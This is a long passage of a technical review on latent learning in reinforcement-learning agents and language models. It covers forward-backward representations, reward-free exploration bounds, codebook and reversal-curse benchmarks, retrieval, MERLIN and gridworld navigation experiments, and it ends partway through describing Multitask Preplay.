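M is the successor representation's count of future visits to s′ for an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows π_z. F and B are neural networks that each output d numbers, and FᵀB multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. F represents where the agent is heading, and B represents the ways of reaching s′. The factor ρ(s′) is the frequency of s′ in the training data. In each state s, π_z takes the action a that maximizes F(s, a, z)ᵀz.

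When given a reward function r, the agent averages B(s′)r(s′) over states from the training data. It then follows the policy labeled by this average, z_r. No weights change. In the small maze, an ideal agent of this kind would have a policy for reaching C from S even if it had rarely entered C while exploring. It would correctly turn right where the successor-representation agent turned left.

A real agent may fall short of this ideal. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove that an exact representation needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. The small maze has six of these, but a robot with continuous positions and movements has infinitely many. With a smaller d, the predicted values are arbitrarily wrong for some reward functions. Training is also circular, because F and the policies depend on each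 other, and the standard proof of convergence does not apply. In an environment with only three states and three actions, the algorithm still hadn't found the correct representation after 100,000 updates.

Zheng and colleagues avoid the circularity by learning F and B only for the behaviour that produced the data. The agent then chooses the best action, assuming it will return to that behaviour afterwards. This one-step version converged in the three-state test. It scored 645 on the quadruped, where the original method scored 246, and 379 on the walker, where the original scored 400. But it relies on the same assumption as the successor representation, so it would also turn the wrong way in the unevenly explored maze. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that one step of improvement may not be enough for some tasks.

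Their comparison also includes two mazes for a simulated four-legged robot, where layout matters more than it does for a walker on flat ground. Two methods that explicitly learn distances to goals had the best scores, 34 and 29. The original forward-backward method scored 25 and 16, and the one-step version scored 30 and 11.

Forward-backward agents usually learn from data that another agent collected. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests zero-shot control from images on 16 tasks, using data from explorers with four different bonuses. In *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) use the representation to direct exploration, sending the agent where its own predictions are most uncertain, and report that it then needs considerably less data. *BFM-Zero*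 (2025) applies the forward-backward method to humanoid robots, but also uses recordings of human movement to keep the policies close to human behaviour. Its exposure phase therefore gives the agent a good deal of information about which behaviours will be useful.

### The price of being ready for any reward

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) work out mathematically how much exploration would be enough for every possible task in an environment with finitely many states. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes without seeing rewards. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, which an adversary may have designed, and must compute a good policy from its recorded data without acting further.

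Their theorem states that an algorithm exists which, with probability at least 1 − p, produces ε-optimal policies for any number of reward functions. These may even be chosen one after another in response to its earlier answers. A policy is ε-optimal if its expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The number of exploration episodes is at most

c [H⁵S²Aι/ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³/ε]

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and c a constant. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and ι stands for log(SAH/(pε)). When ε is small, the first term dominates.

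Jin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with this guarantee needs on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes. Learning for a single reward known in advance takes about SAH²/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Preparing for any reward therefore takes about S times as many episodes, or roughly 100 times as many in an environment with 100 states.

The reason is easiest to see at a single junction where each of two actions leads at random to one of 100 boxes. If the agent knows the reward in each box from the start, it only has to estimate one number per action, the average reward. It can misjudge the probabilities of many boxes, because most of these errors cancel out in the average. If the rewards are set later, an adversary can put them in the boxes whose probabilities the agent has overestimated for the worse action. To guard against this, the agent must know all 100 probabilities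 for each action. The proof of the lower bound places many such junctions at the ends of a branching tree, so that a later reward can make the choice at any one of them matter.

The agent needs fewer extra episodes when it has fewer rewards to prepare for. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an algorithm for N reward functions that needs on the order of H³SA log(N) log(1/δ)/ε² episodes, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. That number grows linearly with S and only logarithmically with N. In a maze where each turn always leads to the same place, the agent has no probabilities to estimate. It can learn where a turn leads by taking it once, so the difficulty is reaching every turn.

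Jin and colleagues solve that difficulty by giving the agent artificial goals. For every state and time step, their algorithm defines a reward for being in that state at that time and learns a policy for getting there. It then runs policies picked at random from this set and records the transitions, which a planner later uses to find a policy for the given task. States that are too hard to reach to affect the expected reward don't need to be mapped accurately. The agent therefore pursues goals while it explores, even though the environment gives no reward.

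### Whether this is latent learning

A bonus does not by itself disqualify these experiments, since Blodgett's rats may have been curious too. It becomes a problem when it rewards behaviour that the later task also rewards. A walker that receives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar positions has to get off the floor, so it practises part of standing and walking. The rules of the environment can have the same effect. Laskin and colleagues point out that in an older set of simulated robots, the episode ends when the robot falls over, which teaches it to balance before it is given a task. Their benchmark avoids this by using episodes of fixed length. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), whose agents set their own goals in grid worlds, acknowledges that the designers' definition of a goal builds in a bias about which behaviours are worth mastering.

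An experimenter can check whether the agent has already learned much of the later task from its bonus by scoring it on that task while it is still following the bonus. Another check is to collect the data with random actions, which earn no bonus. Rajeswar and colleagues found that random actions were among the more useful ways to explore with the arm, so some of the benefit there did not depend on a well-chosen bonus. In Craftax, by contrast, Keller and colleagues found that many entropy and competence bonuses were no better than random exploration, although the best curiosity bonuses were better.

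Better control of movement or better image processing probably explains much of the gain on the benchmark. The walker and quadruped tasks have no hidden food and no route to remember. The agent can learn how its joints respond, which is part of a world model, but it can also benefit just from learning to balance or to find its legs in an image. Pre-training helped more reliably with images than with measurements, which suggests that part of the benefit came from learning to process images. Replacing the actor, as Keller and colleagues did, removes habits of movement but keeps the learned image processing.

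Like the experiment by Menezes and colleagues, this one lacks a control group that explores a different maze. Here, that maze would have the same wall textures, and the agents would have the same body and bonus. They would learn to walk and to see, but not the layout of the test maze. Comparing them with a group that had no pre-training would show how much the general skills help.

All groups should be tested on the new goal before any further training, for the same reason as in the small maze. Later scores can rank the groups wrongly. In Craftax, Keller and colleagues found that extra training in imagination, up to 50,000 updates, raised agents' scores before practice but lowered their scores after it. An experimenter who saw only the later scores would conclude that the extra training had taught the agents nothing useful.

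An agent can be tested on its first attempt at a task only if it has some way of knowing the goal. Forward-backward agents typically infer the goal from reward values for a large sample of remembered states, whereas the rats that Tolman began feeding late in the experiment found one meal in one place. A fairer comparison would show the agent a reward at a single location. That may be a harder test, since Zheng and colleagues suspect that their one-step method does poorly on some goal-reaching tasks because a single rewarded state gives it only one backward representation.

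If the agent fails the task, its experience may not have contained enough information to solve it. The reward-free theory suggests checking this by giving a planner the recorded steps and the new reward. If the planner finds a good route, the data were sufficient, and the agent failed because of what it learned from them or how it used what it learned.

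## Codebooks and reversed relations in models trained from scratch

A language model always has a task during training, so nobody can put it in the equivalent of Blodgett's empty maze. But an experimenter who writes the training text can decide how the text uses each fact. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) based a set of tests in *Latent learning* on this idea. Their training text states certain facts many times but never uses them in one particular way, and the tests then require that use. They trained small models from scratch on artificial text, so they knew everything each model had encountered.

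They expected the models to fail because they hypothesize that such networks learn information only to the extent that the current task needs it, and later apply it only when the new task cues it directly or by association. They claim only that networks generalize badly in this way, not that networks generalize badly overall.

### A formal sketch

Let x be the text the model reads, t a task cue such as a question, and f(x, t) the correct answer. A training example is the sequence [x, t, f(x, t)]. Let t′ be the cue for another task on the same text, one the model has learned to do from other examples. If x is "Plato taught Aristotle", t might be "Who did Plato teach?" and t′ "Who taught Aristotle?" The answers are the same whether or not the sentence is in the input, so let x′ be an input without it, such as no text at all. Pairing each input, x or x′, with each cue, t or t′, gives four conditions.

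| Condition | Sequence | The model reads | Answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward with context | [x, t, f(x, t)] | Plato taught Aristotle. Who did Plato teach? | Aristotle | Succeeds |
| Forward without context | [x′, t, f(x, t)] | Who did Plato teach? | Aristotle | Succeeds |
| Reversal with context | [x, t′, f(x, t′)] | Plato taught Aristotle. Who taught Aristotle? | Plato | Succeeds |
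| Reversal without context | [x′, t′, f(x′, t′)] | Who taught Aristotle? | Plato | Fails |

The latent task is to reverse a relation without context. Its component checks are the forward relation without context, which tests whether the model has stored the fact, and reversal with context, which tests whether the model can reverse the fact.

Lampinen and colleagues predict that training on t will not generally store the answer to t′, because training only adjusts the weights for the question that appears in the text. They predict this even if the model, after reading x, would rate t′ as a likely next question and answer it correctly if asked.

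The sketch does not specify how different t′ has to be from t. Lampinen and colleagues say "sufficiently different", and they allow that simple associations can let a model transfer from one task to another. A defender of the hypothesis could therefore attribute any success to the two tasks being too similar. The hypothesis is testable only if the experimenter decides in advance which tasks are different enough, as Lampinen and colleagues did with their benchmarks.

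### A codebook with an unused entry

A codebook in these experiments is a table for replacing symbols. Suppose codebook 7 replaces a with 31, b with 8 and c with 90. The training text gives this definition, along with many encoded strings, such as a b b a followed by 31 8 8 31. None of the strings for codebook 7 contains c, but the model practices encoding c with other codebooks. The latent test then gives the model the label of codebook 7 and the string c c to encode, without the definition.

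| Test | Input | Correct output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Codebook 7, request for the definition | a:31, b:8, c:90 | Passes |
| Practised encoding | Codebook 7, new string b a b | 8 31 8 | Passes |
| Encoding with the definition | Codebook 7, a:31, b:8, c:90, string c c | 90 90 | Passes |
| Latent encoding | Codebook 7, string c c | 90 90 | Close to zero |

The experiment used 4,096 codebooks, each mapping the same 40 input tokens to tokens from a set of 128. The training text contained 129 documents for each codebook: one with only the definition, 64 with only an encoded string, and 64 with both. In a subset of the codebooks, the researchers kept some entries out of every encoded string. Those entries still appeared in the definition, which was in 65 of the 129 documents, and the model had to predict them there like any other token. Training therefore rewarded the model for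 learning these entries far more than a sated rat is rewarded for noticing food.

The model was a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, with 12 layers and an estimated 100 million weights. It passed all the component checks in the table and could apply a new codebook when the definition was in its input. It failed only when it had to encode the held-out entries from memory.

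These component checks are well chosen because they cover the same entries as the latent test. If the recall check had used other codebooks, the model might have failed the latent test because it hadn't learned the entries it needed. But reciting a definition in its practised form is easier than finding one entry in it. Many people who can recite the alphabet have to run through part of it to say which letter comes before q. A stricter check would prompt the model for only the definition's entry for c. If the model failed that too, the problem would be in recalling the entry, before encoding begins.

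Training may also have taught the model to avoid the correct answer, since every encoded string for codebook 7 trains it to produce tokens other than 90 in that position. This resembles the thirsty rats' habit of going to the water side, which may have hidden what they knew about the food. The habit doesn't always prevent the correct answer, because the model writes 90 when the definition is in its context. One way to measure the habit's effect would be to compare the model's probability for 90 with its probabilities for the 88 or more tokens outside codebook 7. Training on encoded strings has discouraged those tokens just as much, so if 90 ranked above them, the definition would have had some influence.

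### Relations that the model must turn around

The simple reversals benchmark avoids this problem. It has 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with a reverse (for example, the reverse of "contains" is "is a subset of"). Every entity has one partner for each relation, which makes 20,000 forward facts and 20,000 reversed facts. The training text includes all the forward facts and 19,800 of the reversed facts. The other 200 are the latent test. Random tokens around each fact vary the wording, and an eighth of the documents include a fact together with its reverse.

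The model answered forward questions about the 200 facts correctly, and it could reverse a fact given in its input. When the forward fact was not in its input, it almost never gave the correct reverse. Training had not discouraged the correct answer here, because the text contained no other answer to the same question. The names were also familiar as answers, since the training text included nearly all the reversed facts about each entity.

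*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains the basic asymmetry. Training on "A is B" directly strengthens the prediction of B from a context containing A. The reverse question requires predicting A from a context containing B. The training sentence gives no example of this, because A comes first and the model predicts it before seeing B.

The model probably failed to learn a rule for reversing facts from the 19,800 examples because it could learn each example separately. If the text contains both "Plato taught Aristotle" and "Aristotle was taught by Plato", the model can memorize both sentences without deriving one from the other. Only the documents with both directions train it to reverse a fact, and there the fact is already in its input. It therefore learns to reverse facts in its input, as the component check showed, but gets no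 practice at reversing facts it has memorized.

### Changing what the model has to predict

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) repeated the simple reversals experiment with the same architecture. Chaudhry also co-wrote the original study, so the replication is not fully independent. Ordinary next-token training again scored near 0%. Masked training, which hides a word anywhere in a sentence and has the model predict it from the words on both sides, scored 100%. A variant for ordinary language models, which puts the complete sentence after a copy with a gap in it, scored 99.5%.

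These scores depend on training that covers most of the reverse task. Hiding "Plato" in "Plato taught Aristotle" makes the model predict the teacher from the pupil, using the same fact that the test asks about. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the first entity, accuracy fell to 0% with both methods. The masked model still has to infer something, because the test question uses the reverse relation, which the model never saw with that fact. It also does more than pair names, since it did not answer with the first entity when the prompt put the second entity in the first one's position. Coda-Forno and colleagues allow that one could call this behaviour latent learning. By the stricter definition, which rules out practice on the same material, it is a borderline case at best.

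They also examined how the models store the facts. For 20 facts, they compared the network's internal activity when it was about to complete the forward version with its activity for the reverse, and the two stayed far apart. After the training with gaps, a linear classifier also could not tell pairs made of a fact and its reverse from pairs of unrelated facts. This suggests that the models store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries, although a linear classifier could have missed a more complicated connection.

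They also found that a model can be trained on text containing a name without learning to produce that name. They trained a masked model on forward facts in which the second entity was never masked. The model had to use that entity to predict other words, but it scored 0% when asked to fill in the entity's name in the same facts. They point out that developers often train chat models to predict only the answers, which could have a similar effect on information in the questions.

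Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, argue that next-token training does not have to fail at reversal. They keep the training method and add sentences to the training data that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They prove that a one-layer transformer trained on forward facts and these identity statements will reverse the facts, while one trained on forward facts alone will not.

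A simplified version of their argument uses two names and a table with a row for each possible answer and a column for each name in a question. Learning that Plato taught Aristotle puts a 1 in the Aristotle row under Plato. To answer the reverse question, the network needs a positive number x in the Plato row under Aristotle. For this type of network, gradient descent (the usual training procedure) tends towards tables with a small nuclear norm, a measure that is lower when rows overlap.

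| Answer | Question names Plato | Question names Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Plato | 0 without identity statements, 1 with them | x |
| Aristotle | 1 | 0 without identity statements, 1 with them |

Without the identity statements, the nuclear norm is 1 + x, so training leaves x at 0. With them, it is √(5 − 2x + x²) for x between 0 and 1. This falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, where the two rows are the same, so training fills in the reverse fact although no example contains it. (The actual proof also takes account of the relation in the question, which keeps the answers apart.)

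The proof by Ma and colleagues fixes the vector for the reverse relation as exactly the negative of the forward one, so the network never has to learn that the two are opposites. Their test of the theory used ten pairs of names. When they fine-tuned a pretrained model with a billion weights, plain identity statements did not work. Accuracy reached about 50% after they reworded some of the statements as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which gives the model practice at answering a question about a wife with Alice's name. Their results are good evidence that the failure to reverse facts depends on the training text as well as on next-token prediction, but they don't show that a network trained on ordinary text will reverse facts.

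### When association gives the answer away

The codebooks and the simple reversals give a model almost no clues to the answer. The third benchmark, semantic structure, is closer to ordinary knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues generated 11,000 documents about 1,100 entities arranged in a hierarchy of categories, in which lower categories inherit properties from higher ones. The model chose among 64 answers, so random guessing would be right 1.6% of the time.

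There were four kinds of question.

- Rephrasings keep the order of a relation but change the wording.
- Reversals ask for "mammals include dogs" when the text contained "dogs are a type of mammal".
- Syllogisms combine two facts, such as that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded.
- Category holdouts concern an entity about which the text states only its parent category. The model has to infer everything else.

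In one version of the benchmark, the baseline model did fairly well even on reversals, because it could exploit the fact that similar entities have similar properties. If the text never states that eagles have wings but often mentions eagles alongside other birds, and other birds alongside wings, the model can pick "wings" without inferring that eagles have them. Scores dropped when Lampinen and colleagues took the questions and the wrong answers from the same branch of the hierarchy, so that the options had similar associations.

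Association is a real and often useful form of generalization, but it confounds a latent learning test because the model could get the right answer without having learned the particular fact. Narrowing the options reduces the problem but doesn't show how much of it remains. One could measure this by training another model on the same documents without the sentence that supports the answer. If that model did equally well, the sentence had not helped the first model answer.

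A related problem is that, in a rich set of facts, a model can answer some reversed questions by chaining other facts together, without reversing anything. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) separates these non-strict reversals from strict ones, which can be answered only by turning the stated fact around. A benchmark that mixes the two will make a model look better at reversal than it is.

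### Handing the model the right episode

The models could use a fact when it was in their input, so Lampinen and colleagues tried putting it there. They drew on a theory of the brain called complementary learning systems, in which the neocortex slowly extracts regularities while the hippocampus quickly records particular experiences. They suggest that recalling a whole experience lets an animal use details that had no purpose at the time. They cite mixed evidence from rats with hippocampal damage, which showed no latent learning in a 1968 experiment but did in one from 1982.

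The experiments on the models used oracle retrieval, an experimental aid that places a relevant past document in the input. In the codebook example, the model would see the definition of codebook 7 and some documents about other codebooks, followed by the string c c. Across the tasks, it received three to seven documents, usually including irrelevant ones chosen at random, during both training and testing. The model did not have to predict the retrieved documents, so it learned from the same number of tokens per step as the baseline.

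With oracle retrieval, the models did very well on the latent codebook and reversal tests. The gains on semantic structure were smaller, and were clearest when the options offered few associative cues. The paper also reports a gain for agents that had to find objects in a grid world.

The success of retrieval on codebooks and reversals is not very surprising, because the baseline had already passed the same tests with the information in its input. Retrieval puts that information back in the input, along with some irrelevant documents to ignore. The oracle also finds the relevant episode for the model, which is the step that latent learning is supposed to test. The experiment is therefore best read as showing that the model fails to recall the right episode on its own, since it can do the rest once that episode is in its input.

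Retrieval also gives the model more text to process at each training step, and the extra text alone might help. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training the baseline on much larger batches of documents and having it predict the extra tokens as well. It still failed both latent tests. In another control, on simple reversals, they retrieved only irrelevant documents during training and testing. The model again failed the latent test and did slightly worse on forward questions. This control is like letting a comparison group explore a different maze, because the model gets the same amount of extra experience but not the experience it needs.

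In the most informative control, Lampinen and colleagues removed the training documents in which earlier text helps the model predict later text, such as those where a definition precedes an encoded string or a fact precedes its reverse. They kept oracle retrieval, so the model still had the answer in its input. It mostly failed to use it, scoring only about 12% on the latent reversals and 6% on the latent codebook entries.

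The model had retrieved documents in its context throughout training, but it had little need to use them because the training questions repeat and it could store the answers in its weights. When earlier parts of a document help predict later parts, the model learns to use earlier text, and it then uses retrieved documents the same way. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that retrieval helped less on the semantic structure test because its documents contain few clean examples of this kind. A model with retrieval can therefore fail either because the search found the wrong document or because the model never learned to use the right one.

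The version of *Latent learning* published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 is more cautious than the first. According to the journal's submission record, Lampinen and colleagues revised their claims and limitations in response to reviewers. The abstract now specifies that the benchmarks are controlled and synthetic, and "can" has become "might" in its description of how retrieval complements learning in the weights. The caution is warranted, because experiments on models this small, trained only on invented facts, can't establish how often the failure occurs in a large model that has read the same fact in thousands of different settings. They are better suited to showing that a model can fail even when it has stored a fact and has the skill to use it.

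### Retrieval that has to search

In practice, no oracle is available to identify the episode a question will need. A new experiment in the revised paper gives the model more retrieved documents while keeping the dataset the same size, and test performance falls as the number of documents rises. A system that retrieves many documents to avoid missing the right one will therefore lose accuracy.

Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, tested a real search mechanism on a different problem. Language models judge grammar less reliably in sentences with rare words, and Liu and Kim asked whether stored examples could help. Their system records the network's internal state at each point in the training text, together with the word that came next. At test time, it finds the stored states most similar to the current one and combines their next words with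 the network's own prediction, giving the stored words a quarter of the weight.

The system had to prefer the grammatical sentence in each pair. With GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieval raised accuracy on relative clauses from 41% to 70% when the words were rare and from 89% to 95% when they were common. This narrowed the gap from 48 to 25 percentage points. Retrieval narrowed the gap for every type of sentence tested but never closed it.

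The most important factor was whether the retrieved sentences had the same grammatical structure as the test sentence. For rare words, random examples with the right structure helped more than similar-looking examples without it, and searching by word meaning alone mostly didn't help. Searching by similarity may therefore miss useful episodes in latent learning, where an episode can be useful without resembling the new task. The search is easy when "Aristotle" occurs in both the question and the sentence about Plato, but a commuter who has lost her keys is in a very different situation from one hurrying to work.

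This kind of retrieval would fail the reversal test even with a perfect search, because it returns the word that followed a stored context, and the word stored after "Plato taught" is "Aristotle". To answer "Plato", the model needs the whole sentence in its input, which Lampinen and colleagues provided. The grammar experiment does not test latent learning either, because ordinary training already rewards correct grammar.

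*Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) directly compares searching for the right memory with being given it. The system stores texts in adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a model. When it had to choose three adapters for each question in SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, 28.3% of its answers exactly matched the reference answer. The retrieved adapters did not always do as well as those an oracle picked, but they kept much of the benefit. A design that accumulated memories lost far more when it wasn't told which adapter to use.

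A model can also search its own weights by writing down what it remembers before it answers. Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about them this way. On some questions that need several facts, such as syllogisms, it did about as well as a model with all the facts in its input. It also improved on a separate set of facts that the reasoning training had not covered. Strict reversals remained much harder. The model could replace a reverse question with forward ones by naming candidates and checking each. To find Aristotle's teacher, for example, it could recall whom Plato taught and check whether the answer was Aristotle. It did better than a model that answered without reasoning, but it often got the checks wrong and scored well below what it would have with the facts in its input.

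## Agents that pass objects they are later asked to find

An agent looking for one object in a maze passes others on the way. If it later has to fetch one of those, it can go straight there only if it learned the object's location before it needed the object. DeepMind researchers have tested this twice. In 2018, an agent called MERLIN learned to fetch the right object, but in 2025, agents in a gridworld (a maze laid out in squares) did poorly at finding objects they had passed many times in training. The tests differ mainly in what the agents had practised beforehand.

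### A memory that learns by predicting

Wayne, Hung and colleagues built MERLIN (the Memory, RL, and Inference Network) because other agents were bad at choosing what to remember (*Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, 2018). Some of those agents had a readable and writable memory but learned to use it only from reward. An agent had to store something useful and later use it, both by chance, and then earn a reward. Training then had to connect that reward with the original act of storing, but it looked back over only 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds of play.

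MERLIN stores information whether or not it leads to reward. At each step it does the following:

1. A predictor network uses the memory and the agent's past actions to guess a list of 200 numbers that will summarize the next moment.
2. When the next image arrives, along with the agent's speed and last reward, the network corrects its guess.
3. The agent writes the corrected summary into a new row of its memory. Over the following steps it adds a fading average of later summaries to the same row, so that its memory of a doorway also includes what came after it.
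4. A separate network, the policy, reads the current summary and the memory and chooses an action.

Training adjusts the predictor so that its predictions come close to the corrected summaries and other networks can rebuild the image from the 200 numbers. The predictor must also estimate future reward, which helps it keep task-relevant objects when it compresses an image of about 12,000 values. Reward trains the policy directly, but the policy's training signal does not reach the predictor. MERLIN can therefore store a view of an object that has never led to reward.

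### Apples, a corridor and a glass box

The latent learning level is similar to John Seward's T-maze experiment with rats, which Wayne and colleagues cite. Each episode has three phases. In the first phase, the agent collects four apples, worth one point each, in a T-shaped maze. Each arm leads to a room with a randomly chosen object. The agent can't collect the object and can see it only from inside the room. In the second phase, the agent walks down a long corridor and picks up more apples. This takes longer than the 1.3 seconds over which training can connect a reward with an earlier event.

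In the third phase, the agent is back at the start of the T. A glass box shows one of the two objects, and closed doors now hide both rooms. The agent can open only one door. It gets 10 points for finding the object shown in the box and loses 3 for finding the other one, so an agent that picks a door at random averages 3.5.

MERLIN learned to find the right object. Wayne and colleagues compared it with two agents whose memories were trained only on reward, one of which had an external memory like MERLIN's. Both of these agents chose at random in the third phase. The level doesn't need a control group without exposure, because the objects change from episode to episode and an agent that hadn't seen them could only guess.

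The researchers also checked what MERLIN read from its memory. When the glass box came into view, the policy read mainly from a row MERLIN had written in the first phase, while approaching the same object. With episodes in which the agent did not reach the goal removed, a simple classifier could identify which arm held the object almost perfectly from the predictor's memory reads.

It is less clear which part of MERLIN made the difference, because the researchers only tested this on tasks other than the T-maze. When they removed parts of the system, they found that it depended heavily on its external memory and on predicting both its observations and future reward. Removing the fading average did less harm. They also let the comparison agent with external memory learn over a window ten times as long, which helped on some tasks, but the agent never caught up with MERLIN and needed much more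 training.

### What MERLIN had practised

The objects had no reward value when MERLIN first saw them, but the glass box appeared after the corridor in every training episode. The policy earned 10 points when it looked up the right memory and lost 3 when it chose wrongly. Over many episodes, these rewards trained MERLIN to look up objects it had passed, although it had never been rewarded for knowing where these particular objects were.

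MERLIN's storage of objects is closer to latent learning than its retrieval of them. Without the third phase, the predictor would probably still have recorded the objects, because it was trained to reconstruct what the agent saw, but nothing would have trained the policy to look them up.

A stricter test would train the agent on the apples and the corridor alone, then add the glass box and record its first choice. To make this fair, the researchers would have to teach the agent separately what the box means, for example by having it fetch the displayed object when both objects are in plain view. If the agent then chose the right door on its first attempt, it would have used its memory in a way it had never been rewarded for.

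The MERLIN experiment can't show whether an agent without practice would use memories of places that were of no use when it saw them. MERLIN can still reasonably be defended as a model of a rat, because a rat doesn't come to a maze untrained either. Its instincts and any earlier foraging may already favour remembering places that are of no use yet.

### Twenty objects, five of them never targets

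Lampinen and colleagues removed that practice for some of the objects in their gridworld. Each maze has 20 objects and is made up of three-by-three-square rooms connected by randomly placed doors. The agent receives the name of a target and has to walk to it, but sees only the five-by-five block of squares around itself.

In each maze, 15 of the objects serve as targets during training and five never do. The five differ from maze to maze, so an agent learns what a request for the red sphere means in mazes where the sphere is a target. In a maze where it isn't, the agent often passes the sphere during training but never has a reason to go to it.

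Lampinen and colleagues built two versions of the test.

| | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes in training | 3,072, some much more common than others | 100, all equally common |
| Size | 7 by 7 rooms | 5 by 5 rooms |
| What the agent receives | Images | Grids of text characters |
| What it learns from | Reward for reaching the target | Examples of the best route |
| Targets per episode | Five, one after another | One |

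In the reinforcement-learning version, each maze appears with probability proportional to 1 divided by its frequency rank. The most common maze makes up about 12% of episodes, and the rarest appears about once in 26,000 episodes. The agent is therefore often in a maze it has little experience of, where an object it passes on the way to the first target may later be its third target. The latent test uses the most common mazes, which the agent had the most chance to learn.

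In both versions, the agents did well at reaching practised targets from new starting points but much worse at finding the five held-out objects. The failure was less complete than with codebooks and reversed facts, because an agent can find an object by wandering until it sees it. Some of the successes are therefore not due to latent learning.

To find out how often the agents succeed without remembering where an object is, the researchers could ask them for the same objects in mazes they had never visited. Any success there would come from wandering and general skill. The researchers could also compare the agent's route with the shortest one, since an agent that knows where the object is should go there fairly directly.

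### Seeing an object and knowing where it is

Training made both kinds of agent process the held-out objects, not just their targets, yet they still did poorly when asked to find those objects. The reinforcement-learning agents had to reconstruct their images and text instructions as well as earn reward. The imitation model learned, like a language model, to predict the whole sequence of observations and actions.

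Reconstruction alone is weak evidence that the agent has learned a map. An agent can reconstruct an object in front of it without knowing where it is in the maze. The imitation model has a harder task because it must predict each view before receiving it. Knowing what was in the next room could improve these predictions, so training gave the model some incentive to learn where the held-out objects were.

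Researchers could test the model's recall by walking it up to a door and measuring the probability it assigns to the object on the other side.

### When an old episode helps

Giving the agent a relevant past episode (oracle retrieval) raised success on the held-out objects in both versions, but the agent still succeeded far less often on them than on practised targets. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that planning and carrying out a long series of moves is harder than recalling a single fact. In the reinforcement-learning version, the agent may also have had trouble reading the retrieved memory states, because its weights had changed since it saved them during the original episode.

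Longer inputs or larger training batches do not explain the gain from retrieval in the imitation version. Giving both to the model without retrieval made little difference, except when its normal input was very short.

The gain depended on how the agents were trained. When each training episode had only one target, a reinforcement-learning agent with retrieval still reached practised targets but failed on held-out ones. With one target, the agent never has to return to something it passed earlier in the episode, so it gets little practice at using that information. The language models that were given retrieved documents but had not learned to use earlier text failed in much the same way.

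Retrieval also worked badly when the reinforcement-learning agent trained on 100 mazes instead of 3,072. With so few mazes, the agent may have been able to store the practised routes in its weights, and so had little need for its memory. But retrieval did help the imitation model, which also had 100 mazes and one target per episode. Lampinen and colleagues do not know why the results differ, and suggest that the training method or the input format may matter.

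The choice of episodes may be another reason. The imitation model received only episodes from the same maze in which the object was visible or was the target. The researchers also found they had to choose episodes that started at or near the agent's current position. With such an episode in its input, the model can follow the old route until the object comes into view and then turn towards it. It does not have to combine several routes or work out how to reach the object from another part of the maze.

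The oracle therefore did some of the navigation as well as the search. The researchers could measure how much by moving the agent's starting point farther from the start of the retrieved episode and recording how quickly its success rate falls.

### Latent for an episode or for all of training

An object's location is latent within an episode if the agent has no use for it when passing the object but may need it later in the episode. It is latent throughout training if the agent never needs it during training. The locations of MERLIN's objects were latent within an episode, and those of the held-out objects in the gridworld were latent throughout training.

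| | MERLIN's T-maze | Held-out objects in the gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object a goal when the agent passes it? | No | No |
| Does the agent need it later in training? | Yes, one of the two in every episode that reaches the glass box | Never in that maze |
| Where could the information be at the test? | In a memory from the same episode | In the weights, unless the researchers retrieve an old episode |
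| Result | Learned to fetch the right object | Much worse than on practised targets |

The gridworld's reinforcement-learning agents also had practice like MERLIN's, but only with the 15 targets. In an episode with five targets, they could learn to find a later target using what they had seen on the way to an earlier one. This practice helps explain why retrieval works for them. Retrieval lets an agent treat an old episode as if it had just happened, so the agent can use information that was latent throughout training in the way it has practised. An agent trained on single targets lacked this practice and failed on the held-out objects even with retrieval.

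MERLIN's success is therefore compatible with the failure in the gridworld. MERLIN clears its memory at the start of each episode, so it would also have to rely on its weights to find an object it had passed in earlier episodes. Its predictor might learn the layout of a maze MERLIN visited often, but its policy would have had no practice using this knowledge to reach the held-out objects.

### Practising other goals in imagination

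An agent can also prepare to find objects before anyone asks it to. In *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025) propose Multitask Preplay, an algorithm in which the agent practises, in imagination, goals it could have pursued but didn't. Similarly, a person who has walked to a coffee shop might think back over the walk and work out how she could have reached a nearby grocery shop.

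The algorithm extends Q-learning and Dyna. Instead of Q(s, a), the agent estimates Q(s, a, g), the future reward for taking action a in state s when the goal is g. A single neural network does this for all goals, so learning the way to one place can help with places near it. When the agent goes back over its experience, it does the following:

1. It selects a stored piece of experience and the goal g that it was pursuing at the time.
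2. For each state in that experience, it randomly picks other goals g′ that are accessible from there.
3. It imagines pursuing each g′ for a limited number of steps, using a model of the environment.
4. It updates its values for both g and g′ from the imagined steps. It also updates its values for other goals from the steps it really took.

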